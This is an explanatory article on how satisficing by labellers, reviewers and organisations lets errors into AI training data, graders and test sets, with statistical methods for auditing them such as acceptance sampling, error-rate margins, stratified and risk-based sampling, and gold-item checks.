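# How shortcuts in quality checks leave errors in AI training, and how to audit for them

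## What gets checked in AI training, and why checkers settle for good enough

Quality assurance (QA) in AI training covers the checks that people and programs use to decide whether to accept labels, data, scoring programs and finished models. Most current AI models learn from examples and from scores on their own attempts, so a mistake in an example or a score can become a mistake in the model. Because nobody can check everything, checkers usually stop once the work meets some standard of acceptability, a habit known as satisficing. Stopping there is often sensible, but it lets some errors through, and these sometimes do a lot of damage.

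### One wrong figure, six stages

Suppose a company is building a model that extracts greenhouse gas emissions from other firms' sustainability reports. The example is close to real work. *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis (Beck, 2025), describes a dataset of emission values taken from PDF reports. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course by survey researchers (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), shows a labelling screen from a related experiment. A table on the screen lists a firm's 2020 "Scope 3" emissions (those of its suppliers and customers) as 533, and a suggestion next to it, presented as AI-generated, gives 523. Suppose the labeller, who has to say whether the suggestion is right, clicks yes.

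The error entered after **collection**. Engineers gathered the reports and checked them against a written specification of what the dataset should contain. They confirmed, mostly with scripts, that the files opened, that firms and years matched the list, and that no report appeared twice.

It enters at **labelling**, where people attach the answer, called a label, to each page. The company tests its labellers with gold items, which are tasks with known answers mixed in among the others. It also gives some pages to two people to see how often they agree, and a reviewer checks a share of the rest. The task's instructions define a correct label. 523 passes if this page is neither a gold item nor chosen for a second look.

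In the next step, **curation**, engineers filter out unreadable scans, near-duplicates and pages that a program scores as poor. They read a sample of what is left and may also train a small model on it to see whether the filter helped. The filter can't detect wrong figures because they look like correct ones.

The **reward** stage does more damage. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The score may come from a reward model trained on human comparisons of outputs, or from a grader, meaning tests, code or another model that turns an attempt into a reward. Here the grader compares the model's answer with a reference solution, the answer accepted as correct. Engineers test the grader by feeding it the reference solution and confirming that it awards full marks. Because the reference solution on file is the wrong answer, 523, the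 grader passes this test and then gives no reward to a model that reads the table correctly.

During **training**, engineers watch the average reward, read some episodes (records of single attempts), and compare both with what they expect from a healthy run. One bad page in many thousands will not visibly change the average. At **release**, staff test the finished model on questions it has not met in training and compare its score with a threshold or the previous model's score. Managers then decide whether to release it, sometimes with a launch date in mind. But the test answers usually come from the same labelling process as the training answers. Beck (2023) points out in *Quality aspects of annotated data* that developers commonly judge a model by how well it predicts a held-back part of its own dataset, so a model that faithfully reproduces erroneous data will score well even though it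 performs badly in use.

After labelling, nobody goes back to the PDF. Each later check uses as its standard something an earlier check let through.

### What satisficing means

The idea of settling for good enough comes from economics. The textbook decision-maker of the 1950s knew all his options and worked out the best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people do such computations in complex choices, and proposed a simpler model. His example is a man selling a house who considers any offer of $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory. This treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though the seller would surely prefer $25,000. Simon's reason is that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

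*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research that followed Simon's basic model, reduces that model to three steps: set an aspiration level; search until an alternative meets it; if none does within a fixed period, adjust the level and search again. A labelling team takes the last step when it can't reach its target for agreement between labellers by the deadline and lowers the target.

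Unlike a house seller, who can read the offer, a QA reviewer cannot tell whether a label is correct just by looking at it. A label of 523 looks right beside a table containing 533, and she would have to look at the table again to catch the error. The shortcut saves her that effort, so her threshold applies to how the work looks, and errors can pass without anyone noticing.

The version of satisficing theory closest to labelling comes from survey research. The psychologist Jon Krosnick set it out in 1991 and restated it in a 1999 review, *Survey Research*. Respondents who answer carefully interpret the question, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgment, and translate that judgment into one of the answers on offer. In *weak satisficing*, they take all four steps with less care. In *strong satisficing*, they skip the search and the judgment, look for a cue in the wording that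 points to an easily defended answer, and pick arbitrarily if they find none. Krosnick treats careful answering and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum.

Krosnick argues that people are more likely to satisfice when a task is difficult, when they are less able to do it, or when they have little motivation to do it well. They may take the first reasonable option in a list, agree with whatever statement they are given, choose a safe answer such as the midpoint or "don't know", or choose at random. As evidence of the tendency to agree, he reports that across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion while only 42% disagreed with its opposite.

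Does this carry over to labelling? Beck's 2023 review argues that it should, since a labelling task, like a survey, puts a stimulus in front of a person together with a fixed set of answers. The three conditions translate easily:

- **Difficulty.** A long report with several similar tables is harder than a short one, and so is a form that makes disagreement laborious. In an experiment in Beck's thesis, people corrected pre-filled values less often when flagging an error meant typing in the right value.
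- **Ability.** In one project that the 2023 review describes, 48% of the people labelling English-language tweets for hate speech lived in Venezuela. Slang and irony are hard going in a second language.
- **Motivation.** Crowdworkers work chiefly for money, and a fixed payment per task rewards speed. Money is not the whole of it, though. In an experiment by Chandler and Kapelner, also in the review, some workers learned that their labels would serve medical research and others that the labels would be thrown away, and a sense of purpose raised the quality of the work. Several studies of higher pay found more labels and no better ones.

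On the emissions screen, a weak satisficer glances at the table, sees a number that begins with 5 and ends with 3, and confirms the suggestion. A strong satisficer clicks "correct" without looking at the table. Almost any gold item with a wrong suggestion can reveal strong satisficing, but only hard ones reveal the weak form, so a set of easy gold items won't detect a checker who only glances at the table.

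The theory has some weaknesses. Krosnick himself reports that effects of answer order, one of its main predictions, were no stronger among people who were less certain of their opinions. He also reports that on rating scales these effects did not grow towards the end of a questionnaire, where fatigue should have made them worse. Beck notes that two classic survey shortcuts, rushing through the questions and giving the same answer down the whole page, had received little study in labelling as of 2023. The three conditions are a decent guide to where to look for problems, but they don't replace measuring them.

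### Labeller, reviewer, organisation

A reviewer can take the same shortcut as a labeller, and her task encourages it. She sees a finished answer and a question like "is this right?", a yes-or-no format that Krosnick calls seriously problematic because people tend to agree. An inattentive reviewer makes mostly false accepts, meaning she passes wrong work. A reviewer paid for each fault she finds may lean the other way and make false rejects, meaning she refuses correct work.

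The organisation checks no pages itself, but it decides how many get a second look, what score counts as a pass, how many seconds the pay allows for each item and when the project must end. It can satisfice too, by picking a threshold that the current data already meets. Beck's review mentions teams that collect data until the model seems good enough or the money runs out, and calls this a suboptimal strategy. According to Eckman and colleagues, labellers commonly receive a PDF of instructions with no chance to ask questions, start production immediately, and have their work checked after all the data is in. They recommend testing labellers on gold items before they start and monitoring agreement while they work.

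An auditor needs to know which of these people took the shortcut, because the remedies are very different. Replacing a labeller helps if he was careless. But if the pay allows twenty seconds for a table that takes a minute to read, his replacement will soon take the same shortcut. The organisation sets two of Krosnick's three conditions for everyone else: how hard the task is and how much reason they have to care. It also largely determines the third, their ability, through hiring.

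The best-known evidence on why organisations set quality checks badly is an interview study by researchers at Google. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) spoke to 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and countries in East and West Africa, all working in fields where mistakes are costly, such as health and conservation. They studied what they call data cascades, compounding events in which a problem with the data causes harm later on. In their account, 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one, and a reader's notes on the study, *Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, put the share who had experienced two or more in the same project at 45.3%. The cascades were invisible, delayed and often avoidable. Sambasivan and colleagues trace them to conventional practices that undervalue data quality. The paper's title,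 a quotation, reflects the incentive to favour model work, which brings recognition, over data work, which is seen as a chore. Data work is also not the job of any one group. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, Google Research's own summary, points out that collectors, annotators, developers and often legal or licensing teams are all involved.

The 92% figure means that about 49 of the 53 people interviewed recalled cascades in their own projects. It does not measure how often a typical project fails. Without a comparison group, the interviews also cannot show that better incentives would have prevented the cascades. They do show that experienced people in quite different places describe the same pattern, in which a problem starts early and surfaces late. We can only infer whether the pattern is as common in laboratories that train large language models, though the incentive is hardly unique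 to conservation projects.

### When stopping early is the right call

None of this makes thresholds a bad idea. Simon tried his procedure on two chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves from such a position has something like 10^24 legal variations, and by looking only for clearly won positions he got the number to examine below 100. Artinger and colleagues add that even where people know the odds and can calculate the best possible rule for a search, the rule often turns out to be a threshold: keep going until something clears a fixed bar. The real issue is where to put the bar, and a rough sum helps. One more check on an item is worth making when

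p × r × H > c

where p is the chance that the item is wrong, r the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, H the harm that the error would otherwise do, and c the cost of the check.

With invented numbers for the emissions example, a second look takes three minutes of someone who earns $20 an hour, so c is $1. If 2% of labels are wrong and a second look catches 80% of those, p × r is 0.016. The second look is then worth its cost if a wrong figure does more than $62.50 of harm. One wrong label among a hundred thousand training examples probably does less harm than that, so the company should skip the second look. A wrong reference solution in a grader probably does a lot more.

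The calculation leaves out false rejects, which can matter when errors are rare. Suppose a thousand labels contain 20 errors, and the second look catches 16 of them. If it also wrongly rejects just 1% of the 980 correct labels, a company that overwrites every rejected label without a third opinion will spoil about ten good labels while repairing 16 bad ones.

It also leaves out what else the money could buy. In 2008, Sheng and colleagues compared buying a second label for an old item with buying a first label for a new one. According to Beck's review, they found that one label per item is most efficient when labellers are good, and that several are better when labellers are poor. Paying for experts can also be wasteful. In a study of coding people's occupations, which Beck also covers, experts agreed with laypeople about as often as they agreed with each other, so paying for experts there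 would have added very little.

### Why the sum goes wrong

The decision-maker usually counts only the harm to himself when he applies the formula. If he bears a share s of the total harm H, he will check only when p × r × s × H exceeds c. If s is a tenth, the break-even harm in the example rises from $62.50 to $625. A labeller on piece rates has even less reason to check, since the three minutes come entirely out of his own earnings and s is close to zero. Gold items work partly by raising s, because a worker who may be caught has something to lose.

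Delay also does harm, because it removes the feedback that would correct a bad threshold. Artinger and colleagues describe used-car dealers who start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. This crude rule works well because dealers can't miss an unsold car. An undetected label error gives a team no such feedback. The problem gets worse because teams usually estimate p from the errors they have found. A team that checks little finds few errors, concludes that its data is clean, and decides it can safely check even less.

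Copying makes H larger than it looks to the person labelling. Because of the wrong reference solution, the model loses its reward in every episode on that page. If the company then uses the trained model to suggest labels for next year's reports, any errors it has learned will reappear in its suggestions, which labellers are inclined to accept. Eckman and colleagues warn that errors accumulate and amplify when models learn from the output of other models. An hour of checking therefore does the most good when spent on items that affect many others, such as instructions, gold items, graders and test sets.

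Rules of thumb may be defensible in quality checks, because nobody knows H for an error in a model that strangers will use in ways no one has thought of. Artinger and colleagues argue that when people cannot even list the possible outcomes, simple satisficing rules can beat elaborate calculation. That seems right, but the rules that did well in their survey did so where somebody could score the results, in profit or in accurate predictions. A QA threshold that nobody has compared with the true error rate has no such record. The case for an occasional thorough audit is that it provides this comparison.

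### Errors, disagreements and errors that lean one way

A *label error* is a label that is wrong under the task's own instructions. The Scope 3 figure is 533, so a labeller who enters 523 has made an error. But if the company also asks labellers whether a firm's climate pledge is misleading, two careful people may disagree without either being wrong. Beck's thesis distinguishes the two kinds of task by their aim: objective labelling is meant to recover the true label, while subjective labelling is meant to capture what is informative in the disagreement. A majority vote is reasonable for the figure, but for the pledge it may discard the better-informed view. Eckman and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a mostly straight group of labellers rates anti-gay tweets as safe.

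Some disagreements between labellers come from gaps in the instructions. For example, a report may give two totals for emissions from purchased electricity, calculated by different methods. If the instructions do not say which one to record, both answers are defensible, and the instructions need correcting.

The direction of genuine errors matters as well as their number. *Random* errors are unrelated to the item's content. One labeller types 532, another types 553, and over a large dataset such slips partly cancel out, or at least don't teach the model a consistent pattern. *Systematic* errors go in the same direction on the same kind of item. If labellers confirm whatever the screen suggests, and the suggestions tend to take the figure from the wrong column, the model will learn to read the wrong column, and more data of the same sort will reinforce the mistake.

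Satisficing tends to produce systematic errors, because every shortcut on Krosnick's list except choosing at random pushes answers towards the first option, the midpoint or yes. *Satisficing: A Strategy for Dealing with the Demands of Survey Questions*, a methods report from the General Social Survey, found that such answering can "dramatically distort" what researchers conclude from the correlations in their data. Inter-annotator agreement, the most common check in labelling, can miss these errors, since two people who both click "correct" without reading agree perfectly even when they are both wrong.

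Designers can occasionally turn systematic error into random error. Beck and colleagues found that people called a tweet hateful less often when a more hateful one had come just before it. If every labeller sees the tweets in the same order, this effect biases the same tweets in the same direction each time. Shuffling the order for each labeller makes the effect fall on different tweets for different people, so averaging several labels per tweet removes much of it.

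## Choosing how many items to check and what error rate to accept

An auditor who can't check every label usually checks a random sample. The sample size she needs depends on what she wants to know. If a fault affects one item in twenty, she will probably find an example within about 60 checks, but she needs several hundred to measure how common the fault is.

### The chance of seeing a fault at all

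Suppose a fault affects a share p of the items. One item picked at random is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n items are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty item is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample of 100 items has about a 99.98% chance of including at least one faulty item if the fault affects 8% of items, but only about a 1% chance if it affects 0.01%. Developers have found faults this common and this rare in real training runs, one in 8% of episodes and another in fewer than 0.01%.

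To get a chosen chance of seeing the fault, the auditor solves for n:

n = ln(1 − chance) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item, an auditor needs to check 36 random items if the fault affects 8% of all items, 299 if it affects 1%, and about 30,000 if it affects 0.01%. Few teams will read 30,000 items by hand, so for faults this rare the auditor needs a program that can scan everything, or some idea of where to look.

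By the same formula, if she checks n items and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. The limit is the error rate p at which a sample would still have a 5% chance of containing no errors, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. If she finds no errors in 100 labels, the true error rate could still be almost 3%.

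Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends it for samples larger than 30, but also recommends asking how thorough the search for side effects was. Thoroughness matters just as much when checking labels. A reviewer who glances at 100 pages and finds nothing has shown only that fewer than 3% of pages contain an error that a glance would catch.

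### Measuring an error rate

When the sample does contain errors, their share estimates the true error rate, but the estimate is imprecise if the sample is small. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) gives the margins of error for a batch of 1,000 items. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points either way, and a sample of 200 has a margin of 2.75. If 10% are wrong, the margins are 5.5 and 3.75 points. So an auditor who finds five errors in 100 items can't tell an excellent batch with 1% errors from a poor one with 9%.

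They recommend computing the margin with the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method. It finds the lowest and highest true error rates at which the observed number of errors would not be surprising. The simpler formula in many textbooks uses a normal approximation that works badly when error rates are near zero, as label error rates should be.

Once a dataset is much larger than the sample, its size has little effect on how precisely the sample estimates the error rate. A rule such as "check 5% of the data" therefore makes no statistical sense. It requires 50 checks for a batch of 1,000, which is too few for most purposes, and 5,000 for a batch of 100,000, which is probably more than anyone needs.

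### Accepting or refusing a batch

Often an auditor only needs to decide whether to use a batch of labels or send it back, and she can do this with acceptance sampling, without knowing the error rate. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, traces the method to the American military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. The military had to test some bullets to reduce the risk of failures in battle, but testing all of them would have left none to ship.

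A simple plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the largest number of errors k that still allows acceptance. Take the plan "check 50, accept if at most 2 are wrong". If the batch is large and its true error rate is p, the chance of finding exactly d errors is

[n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

and the chance of acceptance is the sum of this over d = 0, 1, ..., k. With 5% errors in the batch, the chances of finding none, one and two are 7.7%, 20.2% and 26.1%, so the auditor accepts about 54% of the time. With 10% errors, she accepts about 11% of the time.

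A plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of acceptance against the true error rate. The table gives points on this curve for three plans. The figures for 52 items come from NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, and the others follow from the formula.

| True error rate | Check 50, accept up to 2 wrong | Check 52, accept up to 3 wrong | Check 305, accept up to 10 wrong |
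|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 92% | 98% | 95% |
| 3% | 81% | 93% | 69% |
| 5% | 54% | 74% | 10% |
| 10% | 11% | 22% | under 0.1% |

The 50-item plan accepts more than half of the batches with 5% errors, even though the two errors it allows are only 4% of the sample. Allowing a third error with almost the same sample size raises that share to about three quarters. Only a larger sample makes the chance of acceptance fall much more steeply as the error rate rises.

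To design a plan, the auditor picks one error rate at which she wants to accept a batch nearly always and a higher one at which she wants to refuse it nearly always. She also sets limits on the risk of refusing a good batch (the *producer's risk*) and the risk of accepting a bad one (the *consumer's risk*). A program then starts with k = 0 and finds the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit. If the producer's risk is over its limit with that sample, the program raises k by one and tries again. Requiring a 95% chance of acceptance at 2% errors and a 10% chance at 5% gives roughly the 305-item plan.

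The two rates should sit on either side of the point where rechecking the whole batch would pay for itself. By the rough sum given earlier, that break-even error rate is

c / (r × H)

where c, r and H are again the cost of a check, its chance of catching an error and the harm from an uncaught one. With the same $1 check that catches 80% of errors, the break-even rate is 5% if a wrong label does $25 of harm. If a wrong reference solution in a grader does $10,000 of harm, the break-even rate is about 0.0125%. No affordable sample can show that a set of reference solutions is that clean, so somebody should check them all.

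An auditor can often save checks by looking at items one at a time and stopping once the answer is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted, using plans meant to accept a batch with 2% errors and reject one with 5%. CoNLL 2003, a set of sentences with names marked, has errors in 6.4% of its sentences. A plan with a fixed number of checks needed 278, while one-at-a-time checking needed about 98 on average. For the IMDB film reviews, which have 2% errors, the figures were 305 and about 155. These savings depend on a cap on the number of checks, because the answer may never become clear for a batch with an error rate between 2% and 5%. Without a cap, one-at-a-time checking on IMDB averaged about 620 checks.

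What the company does with a refused batch matters as much as the plan. If somebody checks every item in it and corrects the errors, the average error rate over all batches after inspection is

P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

where N is the batch size. NIST works this out for the 52-item plan and batches of 10,000. The worst case comes when 6% of the incoming items are bad, which leaves 3.7% bad on average after inspection. Worse batches come out cleaner because the inspectors refuse and correct most of them, but this is expensive. The average number of checks per batch is 753 when 3% of incoming items are bad, and 7,779 when 10% are.

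A company that has budgeted for 52 checks may be tempted to draw a fresh sample instead, hoping for a better result, which is satisficing in its original form. Under the 50-item plan, an uncorrected batch with 5% errors has a 90% chance of passing at least once in three tries, and one with 10% errors has a 30% chance. The plan should therefore allow a second sample only after someone has corrected the batch.

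### When the inspector makes mistakes too

So far the inspector has been perfect. A real one misses some errors and flags some correct labels. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, that she notices 60% of the wrong ones, and that she raises a false alarm on 2% of the correct ones. She will flag

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078

or 7.8% of the labels. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test, and they correct for it with the Rogan-Gladen formula:

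true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here it gives (0.078 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10, the correct answer.

The flagged rate can also be too high. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the same inspector flags about 2.6% of all labels, and most of her flags are false alarms. Her missed errors and false alarms cancel out when about 4.8% of the labels are wrong. Her flagged rate is too low when the true rate is above that, and too high when it is below.

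The inspector's mistakes also affect the plans above. A batch with 10% errors has an 11% chance of passing the 50-item plan if the inspector is perfect, but about a 24% chance with this inspector, who flags only 7.8% of the items. Catching a fault that appears in 0.01% of episodes requires reading 50,000 episodes, rather than 30,000, if the reader notices the fault only 60% of the time.

The formula needs the inspector's detection and false alarm rates, which are hard to measure accurately. Auditors usually test her on gold items, some with correct labels and some with planted errors. If the planted errors are easier to see than real ones, her measured detection rate will be too high. Suppose she catches 90% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones. Using the 90% rate, the formula turns her 7.8% into 6.6%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. The correction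 also widens the margin of error, by a factor of about 1.7 if the correct 60% rate is used, even before counting uncertainty about the two rates. With a small sample, it can even produce a negative error rate, which happens when the inspector flags fewer items than expected from false alarms alone.

### Errors that cluster

The formulas also assume that each check adds independent information. Errors from shortcuts tend to be systematic, so they cluster in the work of one labeller, in reports with one awkward layout, or in RL environments that share a faulty grader.

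Suppose 8% of a company's environments have broken graders, each of which spoils every episode in its environment. An engineer who reads one episode from each of 100 randomly chosen environments has a 99.98% chance of seeing the problem. If he instead reads 20 episodes from each of five environments, his chance falls to 34%, because he has sampled only five environments. Klie and colleagues give similar advice for labels. When labellers mark several names in a sentence or draw several boxes on an image, the auditor should sample whole sentences or images, since the labels inside them depend on one another.

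Drawing items at random from the whole dataset avoids this problem but can leave small groups almost unchecked. Suppose one labeller produced 2% of the labels and got 40% of them wrong, while everyone else got 1% wrong. The overall error rate is only 1.8%, which many companies would accept. A random sample of 100 would contain two of her labels on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. She made nearly half of the errors, and redoing her work would be cheap.

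A *stratified* sample solves this by dividing the items into groups and drawing a set number from each. To get the overall error rate, the auditor weights each group's rate by the group's share of the data. Here the overall rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1%, or 1.8%. If she drew 50 labels from each of the two groups and forgot the weights, her estimate would be around 20%.

The rule of three also works within a group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, applies it to patients of a particular age or sex. But the number of items to check grows with the number of groups. To show that each of 20 labellers has an error rate below 5%, the auditor needs 60 error-free items from each, or 1,200 in all. It makes sense to use few groups and to separate items whose error rates are likely to differ, such as those from different sources,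 from new and experienced labellers, or from before and after a change in the instructions.

### When to sample by risk

An auditor who wants to find and fix errors does better to start with the items most likely to be wrong, because most items in a random sample will be correct.

In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation*, Apple researchers Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) measured how much this saves, using 42,611 ratings of search results that experts had audited. They trained a model to predict which ratings were wrong from information such as the labeller's recent error rate, experience and time spent on the task. The model predicted errors only moderately well. Even so, in music search, auditors who started with the ratings it ranked most likely to be wrong would need about 3,000 audits to catch 80% of the errors, against about 5,000 in random order. Most of the advantage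 came early. Around 10% of ratings were wrong overall, but auditing one of the 100 highest-ranked ratings was more than four times as likely to find an error as auditing one at random. Even with the ranking, catching 80% of the errors meant auditing about half of all the ratings, so a thorough audit would still take a lot of work.

An auditor who checked only those top 100 ratings and treated them as typical would estimate an error rate above 40%. Peters and colleagues warn about this upward bias. They also advise showing the chosen items to auditors in random order, so that nobody expects the first ones to be wrong. Another weakness is that training a model on errors auditors caught in the past doesn't teach it to give a high rank to a kind of error they have always missed.

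Most audits therefore need both methods. A random or stratified sample, large enough for the decision at hand, gives the error rate, and the rest of the budget goes on checking the riskiest items. A sample that favours risky items can also give an unbiased error rate, provided every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The auditor weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 1% chance counts as a hundred items. This doesn't work for a sample taken from the top of a ranking, because the items further down had no chance of selection.

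### How dataset builders estimate error rates

Published datasets rarely meet these standards. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviews 591 papers that introduced text datasets, including 298 in which people labelled or wrote the data. It rates quality management as subpar in about 30% of those 298, meaning the paper reported no agreement figures, validation, manual inspection or error rate. About 45% received a middle grade and 25% the top one.

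One author assigned all the grades and could judge only what the papers reported, so some teams graded subpar may have done checks they never wrote up. But the selection probably makes quality checks look better than they are overall, because it favours popular datasets from leading conferences. The survey describes its figures as optimistic.

Only 18% of the papers with human labelling gave an error rate, and most of the rates they gave share the same faults:

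- **Small samples.** Of the 80 error rates in the survey, 64 came from a subset of the data, with a median of 200 items. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. With a true error rate of 5%, 456 items give a margin of about two percentage points.
- **Sizes chosen without a reason.** No paper justified its sample size statistically. Many teams picked a round number such as 100 or 200, or a fixed percentage of the data.
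- **No margin of error.** Teams usually gave a single figure, sometimes to several decimal places that the sample could not support.

Medical researchers have a stricter convention, which is to explain how they chose their sample size. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, recommends this and gives a Swedish study of avoidable harm in hospitals as one example. The researchers expected such harm in about 5% of admissions and calculated that a sample of 2,000 would let them measure the rate to within one percentage point. They included all the large hospitals and a random selection of the medium and small ones. A dataset paper could include a similarly short explanation of its sample.

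A larger sample would not have fixed the error estimates in the survey's most striking example, though. This was TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two things they mention. Its makers inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Alt and colleagues later examined a biased sample and estimated around 50%. Stoica and colleagues then checked the whole dataset and found that 23.9% of items were wrong.

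The small sample doesn't explain the gap between 6.7% and 23.9%, although Klie and colleagues present this as a case for larger samples. Twenty errors in 300 items give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 10%, and a random sample of 300 from a dataset with 23.9% errors should contain about 72. Unless the sample was far from random, the original inspectors must have missed most of the errors or judged the labels by a looser standard. If they raised no false alarms, they noticed only about 28% of what the later inspection counted as wrong. Checking 3,000 items in the same way would have given about the same 6.7%, with a narrower margin of error.

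## Checking how labellers and reviewers work

An auditor can estimate how many labels are wrong by checking a sample of finished work. The sample doesn't show which shortcuts caused the errors or whether next month's labels will be better, so she also has to look at how people work. A labelling team can test people before they start, mix in items with known answers, time the work, look for repetitive answers, ask people to explain their answers, give the same item to several people, and have a reviewer check the labels. Each check catches only some shortcuts.

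### Tests before and during the work

Qualification tests are practice tasks that people must pass before a company uses their labels. They catch people who can't do the task or haven't read the instructions, and even a short test can be informative. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied millions of image labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. They found that a worker's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone would match the overall average of 87.8%.

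People can beat such a test by working carefully until they pass and then becoming careless. Few people in the study seem to have done that. Among those who completed at least 100 image description tasks, accuracy averaged 97.9% at the start and 96.6% at the end. But the researchers admitted only workers with a 95% approval rating, and they tested the prediction only on those who completed at least 200 tasks, so the figures may leave out the least reliable people. A test-taker can also get the answers from a friend or a chatbot.

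Gold items can be used to keep testing people once the real work has begun. In an experiment by Hata and colleagues, 1,134 workers judged whether phrases fitted pictures, and three of every 58 questions were gold items. The software rejected a worker's task if their accuracy on the last 30 gold items fell below a threshold, which was 96% for half the workers (allowing one mistake) and 70% for the other half. Some workers in each half could see their own rating. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference, which suggests that workers with the lower threshold weren't doing just enough to pass.

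The threshold did affect who stayed. Of the 267 people who had the 96% threshold and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. A strict threshold seems to improve a dataset by driving people away, and some of them are good workers. Someone who gets 94% of gold items right, about the average, has a 54% chance of making at least two mistakes in any 30, which is a score below 96%.

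Gold items catch people who click at random. They also catch people who always click yes, if the correct answer is often no. But the gold items in this experiment were so easy that someone who only glanced at the pictures could pass them. One paired the phrase "A very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress.

Real errors are often harder to see. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested emission values against tables from company reports, a task much like the Scope 3 example. People caught 82% of the wrong values with slips such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. They caught only 31% of the values that broke a rule in the instructions. A company whose gold items were all digit slips would therefore approve labellers who miss most of the rule violations.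 It should build its gold items from errors found in earlier audits, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

Gold items also stop working as checks when workers remember them, which is why Hata and colleagues made 11,290 different ones. Workers compare notes on forums, and if a project sends each ordinary item to only one person, an item that two workers remember is probably gold.

Meta's Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset of 233,319 human comparisons between chatbot answers, combined several of these checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project divided labellers into queues of 500 people who shared a country and language. Each labeller completed ten training tasks. Across all the training tasks, 9.4% were attention tests, gold items so easy that anyone who reads them should pass. For example, one request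 for a school science essay came with one essay and three irrelevant answers, such as a recipe. A queue could start real work only after its labellers had together passed at least 85% of their attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of a sample of their written explanations as medium or high quality. The project also removed individuals who failed two or more attention tests.

A queue could meet the 85% threshold for attention tests with a fifth of its members clicking at random, if everyone else always passed, because someone who picks one of four answers at random passes a quarter of the time. The rule for individuals was meant to remove those people, but at 9.4% of ten tasks, the average labeller saw only about one attention test during training. Few people can have failed two by then, unless the tests were very unevenly distributed. The queue threshold is more useful for checking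 that a group has understood the job than for finding its careless members.

### Speed, repetition and written reasons

A minimum answer time catches people who answer before they could have read the item, but the right minimum is hard to guess. Hata and colleagues found that new workers took 4.5 seconds to check a question and answer against a picture, while practised workers took under 3.4 seconds and were just as accurate. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied a professional platform where people answered questions about objects in street photographs, such as whether an object was a human being. They answered in 0.9 seconds on average, and only 4.2% of their answers differed from the majority's. A three-second minimum would have rejected most of that work.

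The emissions tables took far longer, averaging 48 seconds or more per screen, but Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between a person's total time and accuracy. People who took longer did somewhat better once the analysis adjusted for their age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI. A team can set a sensible minimum time by having a practised labeller do the task as fast as possible. It can also look for people who suddenly speed up, but anyone can get around both checks by leaving the page open.

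Some shortcuts produce answers that are true but useless. Hata and colleagues found people who wrote descriptions so general that they fitted almost any picture. A check for accuracy passes these descriptions, so the researchers measured how much each person's wording varied, using pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams):

diversity = number of different bigrams / total number of bigrams

They then took the gap between the average worker's diversity and the highest, and classed anyone more than that gap below the average as a satisficer. If the average were 80% and the highest 95%, the cut-off would be 65%. By this rule, about 7% of the people writing image descriptions were satisficing, and about 2% of those writing questions and answers.

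Both figures depend heavily on the cut-off. A single worker with unusually varied language raises the top score, which lowers the cut-off and drops some of the satisficers from the count. The figures also cover only one kind of shortcut, so they don't show how many labellers are careless. Labellers can defeat the measure by rewording their sentences, which a chatbot can do for free. Where people choose from fixed answers, the equivalent check is to look for anyone who gives the same answer every time, such as a labeller who accepts every suggestion.

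Asking labellers to write down their reasons makes it harder for them to choose without reading. In Community Alignment, labellers explained every choice during training and 28% of their choices afterwards. Auditors removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to be using AI. Zhang and colleagues report removing more than 350 people for failing several checks over the whole project, which had 3,603 labellers.

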